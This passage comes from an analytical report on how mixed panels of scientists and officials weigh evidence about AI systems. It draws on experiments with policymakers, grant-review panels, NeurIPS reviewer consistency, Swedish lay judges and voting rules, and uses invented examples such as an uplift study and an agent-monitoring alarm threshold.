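| Narrow confidence interval | 1.4 points (not significant) | 6.2 points |
| Randomised experiment, not observation | 3.8 points (not significant) | 5.8 points |
| Study from the same country, not another region | 6.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Recommendation by a local expert | 5.4 points (borderline) | 2.9 points |

Officials were willing to accept a much smaller effect on enrolment in exchange for local knowledge. The median cash-transfer programme in an earlier collection of studies raised enrolment by 5.1 points, so an expert's opinion could outweigh the whole effect of a typical programme. Officials gave up almost nothing for precision, while agency staff gave up more than six points.

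That gap in precision is the best direct evidence that officials and more specialised readers want different things, but it is not very strong. Vivalt and colleagues compared the two groups on seven features and found a statistically significant difference only on this one. Seven independent tests would produce at least one such difference by chance about 30% of the time. Later estimates in *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt 2025), from the 156 workshop participants, have a similar gap (1.2 points against 5.1), but they are based mostly on the same people's choices. The agency staff were also not scientists, and only 14 researchers answered at the workshops, too few to analyse.

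Officials and agency staff may also have both used statistical significance as a shortcut. When the team added a variable for whether each result was statistically significant, it accounted for most of the preference for large effects and narrow intervals. If so, both groups were checking whether the interval excluded zero, as in the "no effect shown" reading of the invented study. The experiment had only three effect sizes and two interval widths, so it could not test this properly.

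### The pull of a big number

A much larger American experiment tested more features but had no comparison group of researchers. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 people who work in city and county government. Each person saw four tables. Each table listed 15 facts about each of two imaginary programmes, and the person chose which to recommend, if either.

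The size of the effect mattered most by far. A large effect made a programme 28 percentage points more likely to win a recommendation than no effect did. Favourable political conditions were worth 8.9 points compared with unfavourable ones, and a low cost was worth 5.7 points compared with a high one. The facts that scientists use to decide whether to believe a result counted for less:

- Statistical significance added 4.2 points.
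- A sample of 5,000 people added 3.2 points compared with a sample of 20.
- A randomised experiment added 2.2 points compared with a focus group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The officials did not discount a large effect when it came from a focus group. They rated the evidence for programmes with large effects as more trustworthy, even though the researchers had assigned effect sizes and methods at random. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. It is worse than ignoring method, because officials who reason this way will sincerely report that they considered the quality of the evidence.

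The halo would be especially misleading in a field with many small studies. Suppose the AI model in the invented study truly adds 15 points. With 40 people in each group, a result has to reach about 22 points to be statistically significant. Every significant result would then overstate the true effect by nearly half or more, and a reader who looked for the biggest effects would choose the most exaggerated ones.

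Large effects were also over 10 points more likely to win a recommendation when the table gave them as a percentage change instead of a difference in percentage points. The invented result can be described in either form: the model adds 15 percentage points to novices' success rate, or it makes a third more novices succeed (24 instead of 18). Both are true, but an evaluator who wants officials to worry would choose the second.

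Caution is needed about who these officials were, because only 0.7% of the people invited took part and only 2.5% of participants held elected office. Participants with more research experience seemed to give more weight to method, as expected, but almost no differences of this kind remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Other experiments give a better impression of officials. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes one in which policymakers read real evidence about policies such as cash transfers. The strong evidence came from several large studies, and the weak evidence from single small studies or anecdotes, such as a local news story about a scheme in Birmingham, Alabama. After strong evidence, support rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. The two results can both be true, because readers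 are more likely to notice a paragraph explaining that several large studies agree than a line in a table giving the sample size. Panel members usually get paragraphs, so they may do better than the people in the American survey.

Officials' preference for local evidence is more consistent. In *Evaluating Use of Evidence in U.S. State Governments*, civil servants from three states preferred programmes with recent evidence from their own state, much as the officials at the development workshops wanted studies from their own country. This preference can reflect a sound worry about external validity, though researchers sometimes treat it as parochial. For example, an official might ask whether novices in a university laboratory resemble the people she is worried about, which is a good technical question put in ordinary language.

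### Different starting points

People can also disagree about a finding because they believed different things before they read it. In Bayesian statistics, a reader's new estimate is the old estimate plus k times the gap between the new result and the old estimate. The weight k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the result. It is larger when the reader was less sure beforehand or the study is more precise, so the reader's estimate moves closer to the result.

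Suppose two panel members both expected the model to add 5 points. One was unsure, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so k is about 0.45 and the invented result moves her estimate to 9.5. The other was confident, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so k is about 0.07 and his estimate moves only to 5.7. Neither has misread the study. Arguing about the confidence interval would not resolve their disagreement, because it comes from how much they thought they knew beforehand.

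Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured such beliefs directly in 400 people, of whom 21% were policymakers (mostly government officials), 40% practitioners and 39% researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects before and after seeing new results. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing technical and political panel members.

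Policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, though they reported knowing less about the programmes. As a group, their guesses resembled the spread of effects in 36 real studies of cash transfers, but individuals were too sure of their own guesses.

The groups were more alike in how they responded to new evidence. Participants generally changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. After six typical studies, a participant with these biases would estimate an effect of 4.5 points, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide. A perfect Bayesian would estimate 4.1 points, with a range 3.2 points wide. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers, practitioners and researchers.

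Policymakers treated both good and bad results as about half a point better than they were, while researchers treated them as about a fifth of a point better. Researchers may be less biased, but the data don't establish this. The sample included only about 80 policymakers, so a real difference between the groups could easily have gone undetected.

It is also hard to say what optimism about school programmes implies for AI. A higher number was good news in these experiments, but in a test of whether a model helps novices do something dangerous, it is bad news for the public and the developer. It may still be good news for a researcher who has warned of the danger for years. The experiments give little reason to expect all technical members to lean the same way.

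Two further results suggest what a panel could do about this. Participants took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes than when they saw the equivalent confidence intervals, so "40 people in each group" may work better than "−7 to 37". They also responded sensibly when they had to divide money between two programmes and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. A panel that can only choose between "effect" and "no effect" cannot express that response.

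### Unwelcome results

Nobody in the experiments described so far had a strong political stake in the answer. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave 954 Danish city councillors a result that some of them would dislike. They first asked each councillor whether public bodies or private companies should provide services, a question Denmark's local politicians argue about constantly.

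One test compared two schools. At one, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not. At the other, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The second school has a higher share of satisfied parents (84% against 77%), but the first has a larger number, so the councillors had to work out the proportions to see which was better. When the schools were labelled only "A" and "B", about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no difference.

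Then the researchers labelled the schools "public" and "private". In this test and a similar one about road maintenance, councillors whose views the numbers supported most strongly were right 84–98% of the time, compared with 38–61% for those whose views the numbers contradicted most strongly. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

In a third test, more evidence did not narrow the gap between supporters and opponents of private providers. Councillors saw one, three or five rows of results about patients recovering from injuries, with the same provider ahead in every row. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from supporters, who became more accurate with more rows, while opponents hardly changed. When the public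 provider was better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Baekgaard and colleagues also tested 1,006 ordinary Danes and found that prior attitudes affected them about as much as they affected politicians, so the study gives no reason to exclude politicians in particular from judging evidence. They did not test scientists, but they mention work by the psychologist Dan Kahan, who found that people inclined to deliberate carefully showed more of this bias, especially if they were strongly partisan. If that finding holds, a technical member's skill with numbers may not protect him from the bias when a result threatens a position he has defended in public.

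Even people whose job includes promoting impartial use of evidence may be biased in how they read it. *Biased Policy Professionals*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, reports experiments on staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The staff's answers changed depending on whether the researchers described outcomes as gains or losses, and they tended to read evidence in line with their ideology. A further experiment suggested that discussion may reduce some of these biases.

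The Danish result suggests a simple precaution for panels. Politics stopped affecting the answers once the labels were removed, so a panel could read an evaluation without the names of the model and its developer, write down what the numbers support, and only then learn whose product it was. This would not work for a famous result or change a member's general views on AI, but it would make it harder to hold a rival's model to a stricter standard than a friend's.

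### When a score helps nobody decide

The studies above gave officials a number with a fairly clear practical meaning, such as a change in school enrolment. AI evaluations often give them a benchmark score, which is harder to interpret. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy and colleagues interviewed people about whether such scores inform research, product and policy decisions. They concluded that benchmarks can show relative progress, especially in academia, but that most do little to inform decisions about deploying a model. A score of 80 is better than a score of 70, but the difference is useful to a buyer or regulator only if the test was designed to inform the decision they face.

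A researcher and an official can look at the same score and reasonably disagree about its worth. A rise from 70 to 80 may be enough to show the researcher that a new training method works. The official needs to know what a model scoring 80 will do in a hospital that a model scoring 70 would not. *More than Marketing?* recommends involving domain experts and members of the affected community in benchmark design, and adds that even an ideal benchmark would not remove the need for human evaluation.

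Much of this advice applies before anyone runs the test. By the time a panel sees a score, the technical members may be unable to answer the official's question from the data and can only tell her so.

### Who gets to define "harmful"?

A panel may also disagree about what the evaluation was supposed to measure. Whether a model produces "harmful" text depends on what counts as harm, and social scientists have long worked with concepts of this kind, such as poverty and democracy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai, Pangakis and colleagues, 2024) borrows a four-level framework from the social sciences. The invented study can illustrate the four levels.

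| Level | In the invented study | What a panel member might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: the broad idea | Dangerous help for untrained people | Which dangers matter most? |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition | A higher chance of finishing the task than with internet search | Is search the right comparison? Does speed count as help? |
| Measurement instrument: the procedure | Two groups of 40, a time limit, and a rule for "finished" | Would other graders agree? Does the task resemble the real danger? |
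| Measurements: the results | 24 and 18 | Did the staff record them correctly? |

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to a test procedure, with little or no explicit definition of the idea. The people who write the test questions then define it implicitly. In a test for hate speech, for instance, they have to decide whether a slur counts when members of the group it targets have reclaimed it. If nobody writes that decision down, it is reflected only in the answer key, where an official is unlikely to find it.

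Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that separating the levels would let people with different perspectives debate concepts and would make it easier to question whether a test is valid. This suggests that members of a mixed panel could divide the work. Choosing a definition of harm involves values, so a legislator or a member of an affected group has as much right to be heard as a computer scientist. Once the panel has a definition, checking whether a test measures it is mostly technical work. Under Stanford's eight criteria, the same jurors consider both kinds of question.

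The division is useful, but the two roles overlap. The time limit in the invented study is part of the procedure, so a technical member would probably set it. But suppose the model gives novices a clear advantage when they have one day, while nearly everyone given a month finishes with or without it. Choosing one day then means deciding that speed is a form of dangerous help, which is a judgment about what the public should fear. Conversely, a politician may propose defining harm as "any contribution to a future attack", and a technical member will have to point out that no experiment could measure it.

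Another difficulty is that, after seeing a result they dislike, members can usually find a definition under which the study measured the wrong thing. The objection may be a good one, as the Board of Longitude's was when it asked for copies of Harrison's watch. But political members would have more influence, and less opportunity to abuse it, if they debated the definition before the evaluators began work.

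### How much evidence before acting?

Panel members who agree on the definition, accept the test and understand the interval can still disagree about whether a government should act on a result like the invented one. AI researchers have been arguing about this in public under the name "evidence-based AI policy".

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. The group is itself rather like a mixed panel. It includes computer scientists such as Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, as well as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, and Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office.

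The best argument for demanding good evidence is that weak evidence can support almost any rule. If researchers run enough small studies of a harmless model, some will find alarming effects by chance, and officials who respond mainly to the size of an effect will notice those. A resulting rule may restrict the wrong thing and be hard to repeal once companies have built their business around it. Large developers can afford to comply with a pointless rule more easily than smaller competitors can. After a government raises a false alarm, fewer people may listen to its next warning.

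Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Evidence is scarcer for harms that are rare, slow or visible only to the company concerned than for harms that are frequent and easy to count. If regulators may act only on strong evidence, a company that holds the relevant data has a reason not to examine it too closely. The paper cites the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped to delay regulation and protect business interests.

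The examples of smoking and carbon emissions are persuasive but one-sided, because both turned out to be dangerous. A fair test of early action would also count cases where the feared harm never appeared. The history better supports the narrower claim that a demand for more proof can be a delaying tactic even when it sounds scientific.

Casper and colleagues' first objective is for regulation to help people identify, study and debate the risks of AI, and they list 15 goals to that end. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. This is close to what the other side wants, which is policy that produces evidence. Both sides also have strong technical credentials. Casper and Hadfield-Menell work at MIT's computer science laboratory, and Krueger works at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Counting the technical and political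 members of a panel would therefore not predict how it divides on the question.

A third proposal, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), would leave more of the work to researchers. NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers could probably agree on the invented study's interval, −7 to 37 points, and even on how to run a better study. Their expertise would help less in deciding who should bear the risk until the better study is finished.

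On the invented result, both camps would have good reason to order a trial with about 170 people in each group. Deciding whether the developer may release the model in the meantime is harder. Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, so if the developer plans to let anyone do so, a few months' delay seems minor compared with the risk that the larger trial finds a 30-point effect after release. The case for waiting is weaker if the model will run only on the developer's own servers, because the company can restrict or withdraw it later.

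## When mixed panels discuss a case, whose judgment changes?

The officials and researchers in those experiments weighed evidence alone. Panel members also hear one another's reasons, and some then change their scores. The best records of such changes come from medical research funding and the criminal courts, where panels judge hundreds of cases and each member's score or vote is recorded.

### Patients and scientists with the same proposals

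The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) is an American funder of studies that compare medical treatments. *Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, 2018) describes how PCORI chooses which studies to fund. Two scientists, one patient and one "stakeholder" read each application and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The patients include unpaid carers and advocates, and the stakeholders include clinicians, insurers, company staff and policymakers. Roughly the better-scoring half of the applications go to a panel meeting, where half the members are scientists and one of the scientists chairs. After the discussion, every panel member scores every application discussed.

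*Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, by Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, covers 535 reviewers and 1,312 applications from 2013 to 2015. Before the meetings, scientists scored applications more harshly, averaging 4.9 compared with 4.2 for both patients and stakeholders. During the meetings, each group changed its overall scores on more than half of the applications, and the groups' scores moved closer together.

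That does not show whose judgment changed, because the gap would close if patients became stricter, scientists became more lenient, or both. One clue is that the best predictor of every group's final scores was the scientists' rating of technical merit before the meeting. Patients and stakeholders did not have to rate technical merit, so many of them probably arrived without a firm view of it and adopted the scientists' view. But patients might also favor well-designed studies for their own reasons, and the scientists' ratings would then predict their scores without influencing them.

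The reviewers' own accounts suggest that scientists and patients influenced each other. In every funding round, more than 80% of each group agreed that other reviewers' input had affected their final scores. Between 40% and 53% of scientists agreed strongly, compared with 31–45% of patients. But reviewers may have overstated this influence to avoid seeming closed-minded, and some scientists may have been thinking of input from other scientists. PCORI's staff also ran both studies and had an interest in finding that their unusual procedure worked.

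PCORI funded 121 of the applications, about 9%. An application was more likely to be funded if any of the three groups had thought it likely to improve care, so non-scientists' opinions were associated with funding. For patient-centredness, meaning how well a study addresses what matters to patients, Forsythe and colleagues report that scientists' ratings were associated with funding but patients' ratings were not, even though patients would seem to be the experts on it.

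Scores can also change without affecting the outcome. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion in ordinary scientific panels moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

PCORI's first round, in November 2012, at first seems to be much better evidence that non-scientists change results. According to *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review*, 363 scientists first scored 480 applications on their own, then a mixed group of 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 stakeholders took over the reviewing. The systematic review *Peer review of health research funding proposals* reports that only 13 of the 25 applications with the best final scores had been in the scientists' top 25. It also reports the conclusion that patients and stakeholders had influenced the funding decisions. The non-scientists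 seemed to be the harsher judges in that round, the reverse of the later pattern, so there is no reason to expect lay members always to be generous.

Nearly half the list changed after patients and stakeholders joined. To judge whether they caused the change, we would need to know how much of the list a second group of scientists would have changed. PCORI did not try a second group, but a machine-learning conference did.

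### Two committees of experts

The NeurIPS conference accepts about a quarter of submissions. In 2021 its organisers gave 10% of submissions to two separate committees of reviewers, neither of which knew the other existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compared the committees' recommendations on 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of its papers, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often than that, but not by a wide margin. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

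In PCORI's first round, 12 of the final top 25 (48%) were new to the list. Two groups of scientists could easily have differed by as much, so the turnover in 2012 is weak evidence that patients and stakeholders made the difference. Two groups of scientists might even have differed by more, because PCORI's list was far more selective, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found that agreement gets worse towards the top. The two NeurIPS committees picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight with a talk or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. The comparison is rough, since the fields differ and PCORI's second group may have known what the first one thought.

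Of these examples, NeurIPS is the closest in subject to AI evaluation. Its reviewers are technical members in this report's sense, and they have to judge whether a paper's experiments support its claims. But they spend much less time on each paper than an advisory panel could spend on one important test, and they have to reject most of the papers they read.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked senior reviewers about the split decisions and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision after seeing the other committee's reasons, and in only 7%, the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. Some splits were about how valuable a contribution was, while others arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect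 proof, that the other had missed.

For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. Someone who saw only one committee's vote would have had good reason to think the case was clear.

### Agreement inside the room

Discussion can make this false confidence worse. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 people experienced in reviewing for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They split the reviewers into four panels, gave each panel applications from the same pool of 25 cancer research proposals, and filmed the meetings. Most reviewers said the meetings were very similar or identical to real ones.

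The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give the figures:

| Comparison | α |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers before discussion | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel after discussion | 0.67 |
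| Different panels after discussion | −0.05 |

After discussion, the members of each panel agreed on scores, but those scores differed from panel to panel. The researchers had predicted that discussion would bring the panels closer to one another.

Part of the reason is that the scoring scale uses vague words. NIH does not define the difference between an "outstanding" application and an "exceptional" one, so reviewers work it out as they talk, and different panels reach different interpretations. For example, one reviewer points out that a colleague's comments were harsher than his score, the colleague adjusts it, and the others learn what a 3 means on that panel. NIH's procedure also encourages agreement. The three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and any other member who wants to score outside their range is expected to say so openly.

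These figures probably make experts look worse than they are. All 25 projects eventually won NIH funding, though for nine of them the panels saw the first version, which had been rejected. When all the candidates are fairly good, small differences of taste make up most of the variation in scores. The same caution applies to *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which concluded that an application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

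*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed a far larger set of reviews, 134,991 from four Norwegian funders, with more encouraging results. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, where researchers commonly treat 0.75 as good. Habitually strict or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of it depended on the particular application or had no identifiable source. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject to agree more than general panel members, but they agreed slightly less.

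One remedy is to use more judges. If r is the reliability of a single reviewer's score, the average of k independent reviewers' scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Hesselberg and colleagues cite a value of 0.29 for single reviewers at one Norwegian funder. At that value, a four-person jury like SafeBench's would reach about 0.62, and passing 0.75 would take eight jurors. The formula assumes that jurors score independently, so it does not apply to a panel whose members agree on a score together.

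An organiser would therefore need at least three panels, two with only technical members and one mixed, to tell whether officials had changed an AI panel's verdicts. The organiser could measure the officials' influence by how much more the mixed panel differed from the technical panels than those two differed from each other. Running three panels is expensive, but without them people will tend to blame the officials for disagreements that would have occurred anyway.

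### Party nominees beside a professional judge

Swedish courts provide something close to this experiment. One professional judge and three lay judges decide serious criminal cases. Political parties nominate the lay judges, and local councils appoint them to four-year terms in proportion to each party's strength. Each lay judge's vote counts as much as the professional's.

*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2019) examines violent crime cases in Gothenburg. Court staff scheduled lay judges far in advance, put them into groups of three, and sent the groups to courtrooms largely by going down a list. Lay judges did not know which case they would hear until they arrived. So if courts convicted more often when a certain party's nominee was present, it was less likely to be because that nominee had sat on cases with stronger evidence.

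With enough cases, chance then ensures that every party's nominees hear about equally strong evidence, so any remaining difference in convictions is probably due to the nominees. The assignment was not perfectly random, since staff balanced each group by sex, age and party, and tried to put experienced people on murder and rape cases. To check it, Anwar and colleagues ran 40 tests for links between group make-up and case features. Two were significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

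The data cover 956 cases from 2009 to 2012. A lay judge from the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party opposed to immigration, raised the share of charges that ended in conviction by 17 percentage points when the defendant had an Arabic name, but made no significant difference for other defendants. A lay judge from the Left Party, which has a feminist programme, raised the share by about 14 points when there was a female victim and had no significant effect in other cases.

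The assignment method makes these results more convincing than most research on juries, but the number of relevant cases is small. Only 101 defendants in the sample had a Sweden Democrat on their panel, and about a fifth of all defendants had Arabic names, so the 17-point estimate probably depends on about twenty people. The study also can't show which lay judges were right. Other lay judges may have been too lenient towards some defendants, although it would be odd if such errors matched party programmes so closely.

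Across all cases, having a Sweden Democrat on the panel had no significant effect on convictions. The bias appeared only when a case touched on what the party cared about. A panel judging AI evaluation work might have the same problem. Even if an organiser finds that political and technical members give the same scores on average, a member whose government is promoting a national AI company could still be lenient towards that company's model and score the others normally.

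### Persuaded, or just outvoted?

Lay judges also affected how others on the panel voted. In cases with a female victim, panel members voted to convict on 13 percentage points more of the charges when they sat with a Left Party member than when they sat with more centrist colleagues. The Left Party member may have persuaded them, or they may have seen that they would lose and decided that a formal dissent was not worth the trouble, which Anwar and colleagues call dissent aversion. Swedish verdicts don't have to be unanimous, yet fewer than 2% of lay judges dissented on whether to convict.

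In the 2015 version of their paper, Anwar and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They estimated how each lay judge would have voted without influence from the others, then worked out the verdicts. Somebody dissented in about 20% of the simulated cases, but only 4% of the real cases had a dissent on the verdict. Much of the agreement in court was therefore probably politeness or convenience.

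The simulation also suggested that most of the political effect on verdicts came from the nominees' own votes rather than from persuading colleagues. Winning over a colleague whose vote decided the case accounted for about 18% of the Left Party's effect and less than 6% of the Sweden Democrats'. A later draft used another method and estimated that at least 15–30% of the influence on colleagues' votes reflected more than a wish for unanimity, so some people did change their minds.

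These estimates cover influence among lay judges, but not how often a political nominee changed the professional judge's mind, which is the closer parallel to an official persuading an engineer. A criminal court also differs from an AI panel because it applies a settled standard of proof to one past event. An AI panel often has to agree on a standard as it works, then apply its finding to models and uses that nobody has tested. The parallel is best for members whom a party or government nominated and who will have to work with the same colleagues again.

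A panel could learn more about its discussions by having members write down a verdict and a reason before anyone speaks, and again in private afterwards. PCORI already collects scores at both points. If a member's score changes but her reasons do not, she may have changed it only to avoid conflict.

### Deferring to the expert

When panel members come from different fields, none of them can check everything the others say. For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how academics cope with this. She interviewed reviewers and, as Pier and colleagues note, watched three interdisciplinary panels award grants and fellowships. She found that panellists followed unwritten rules. They generally deferred to the member whose discipline was at issue and expected the same courtesy in return. They also tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own field, so that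 a historian's project would not lose points for having no experiment.

PCORI has made part of this custom a formal procedure: it requires only scientists to score technical merit. Many of the non-scientists seem content with that. One patient told the institute that "it's the technical merit that prevails", because money spent on a study that nobody can carry out is wasted.

Deference is most useful when one person has noticed something that the others can't see. Suppose eight members of an AI panel admire a test, and the ninth finds that its questions were already in the model's training data. The score may then reflect memory instead of ability, and the eight should not outvote her. Similarly, in the NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee accepted would still be rejected if the other had found a fatal flaw, which happened to four papers. In two further cases, the committees agreed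 that there was a flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal. Those disagreements were partly about how much error a reader should tolerate, and the person who found the error is not necessarily the best judge of that.

The same thing can happen less visibly when an expert recommends a number. In an invented example, a panel is judging a monitor, a program that watches an AI agent and flags actions that may be harmful. The evaluators tested it on 1,000 actions, of which 20 were harmful. The monitor gives each action a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm.

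| Alarm threshold | Harmful actions caught (of 20) | Harmless actions flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 98 |
| High | 12 | 10 |

A technical member says that the high threshold is standard, and the others defer to her because thresholds seem like a technical matter. She may well be right that most engineers use it. But the high threshold misses six more harmful actions in order to avoid 88 false alarms, so it makes sense only if missing one harmful action is less bad than investigating about 15 harmless ones. She can't tell from her technical training whether that is true, because it depends on what the agent could damage, who would suffer, and who pays for the investigations. An official responsible for a hospital might reject the high threshold, while a company that uses the agent to sort invoices might accept it.

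If the panel asks her for the whole table instead of a recommendation, it can still rely on her for every number. The members can then argue openly about the 15 to 1. This is harder when the choice lies deep in the design of a test, because the other members have to know a choice was made before they can ask about it.

Panels can't count on technical members to point out all such choices. NeurIPS reviewers could flag a paper for ethical review over concerns such as privacy or discrimination. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the flags weren't purely random. These reviewers had plenty of other work to do, and a panel that gave one member the job of looking for value choices would probably find more.

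Deferring to scientists on everything that sounds technical can also waste what the other members know. PCORI's reviewers said patients and stakeholders were especially good at judging whether a study was feasible, for instance whether its demands on participants were realistic. Feasibility is a question about research design, but someone who has lived with an illness may know better than a statistician how many people will drop out. On an AI panel, an official who has run a benefits office may be the only member who knows that staff there approve nearly everything a computer recommends. A test that assumes staff review those recommendations carefully would then have a technical fault, and the engineers should defer to her.

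## How far does the voting rule decide the verdict?

After panel members finish talking, somebody has to combine their opinions into one verdict. Different reasonable ways of doing this can produce opposite verdicts from the same opinions.

### Weights and minimum scores

Suppose a mixed jury scores two new AI tests, X and Y, out of 10. The technical members give X a 9 and the political members give it a 4, perhaps because it is clever but no regulator could run it. Both groups give Y a 6.

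| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each group | 6.5 | 6 | X |
| Technical 0.4, political 0.6 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Technical 0.3, political 0.7 | 5.5 | 6 | Y |
| Equal weight, but each group's score must reach 5 | Out | 6 | Y |

If w is the weight of the technical score, X gets 9w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 5w, while Y always gets 6. X therefore wins whenever w is above 0.4.

Organisers can set w without meaning to. Averaging all the jury members' scores gives each group a weight equal to its share of the seats. With three technical and five political members, w is 0.375 and Y wins. Adding one technical member raises w to 0.44, and X wins. An unweighted total also favours the group whose concerns appear most often in the list of criteria. Stanford's organisers gave four unranked awards, so they did not have to defend a total.

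A group's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If the technical members use marks from 2 to 9 while the political members stay between 5 and 7, the technical members will mostly determine the ranking, even with equal weights. An organiser could rescale each member's marks to have the same average and spread. But a member who gave every entry a 6 or a 7 may have thought them about equally good, in which case rescaling would exaggerate her small preferences.

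General strictness matters much more with a minimum score than in a ranking. If the political members took two points off every entry, X would still beat Y on the equal-weight mean, by 5.5 to 5. With a minimum of 5, both entries would fail. Groups do differ in strictness. PCORI's scientists started out 0.7 points harsher than its patients on a nine-point scale.

### One question or two?

Certification requires a yes or no, and combining yes-or-no answers causes a different problem. Suppose seven members may certify a test only if it is both valid and relevant to the decision at hand.

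| Members | Valid? | Relevant? | Certify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | No |
| Two | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 5–2 | Yes, 5–2 | No, 3–4 |

The test gets its certificate if the chair takes a vote on each condition and certifies when both pass, but not if the chair asks only "Should we certify?" Every member is consistent, so the difference comes from which question the chair asks.

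The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give complete and logically consistent answers if it must also handle any consistent set of opinions, count all members equally, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Voting on each condition drops the requirement to settle every question in the same way, because the panel never votes on the certificate itself.

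The gap can widen as conditions are added. If there were seven conditions and each member rejected a different one, every condition would pass 6–1, but no member would want to certify.

Separate votes show why the panel reached its verdict. A developer whose test fails can see what to fix, and others can check the panel's reasoning on each point. But in the example the panel would issue a certificate that four of its seven members think is a mistake. Separate votes also give members a reason to misreport their views. The two who find the test valid but irrelevant could both vote "not valid", which would turn 5–2 into 3–4 and get them the refusal they want. The public record would then wrongly show that most of the panel found a technical fault.

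A higher threshold prevents the contradiction. If six of the seven members accept each condition, at least five accept both (6 + 6 − 7). More generally, if over three-quarters of a panel accept each of two conditions, more than half accept both. But fewer tests pass under a higher threshold, and the one in the example would no longer pass.

A recent vote on a cancer drug combined two such conditions in one question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside advisers on difficult decisions. In July 2026, one of them voted 10–3 that a melanoma drug's results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful" (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). FDA scientists had argued that the company had not clearly shown that the drug worked and that its survival analysis could not be interpreted. The trial had no comparison group, and *How RP1 Plus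 Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma* (Doherty, 2026) describes a public hearing about how much weight such a trial should carry. The FDA approved the drug in August, after rejecting it twice.

Ten members accepted both parts, so a majority accepted each and there was no dilemma. The tally doesn't show what the other three objected to. If seven had voted no, their objections would have mattered, because a company can run a better trial if the panel couldn't interpret the results, but may have reason to drop the drug if the panel found the benefit too small.

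### When are several judges better than one?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the main mathematical argument for majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If members judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single member. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

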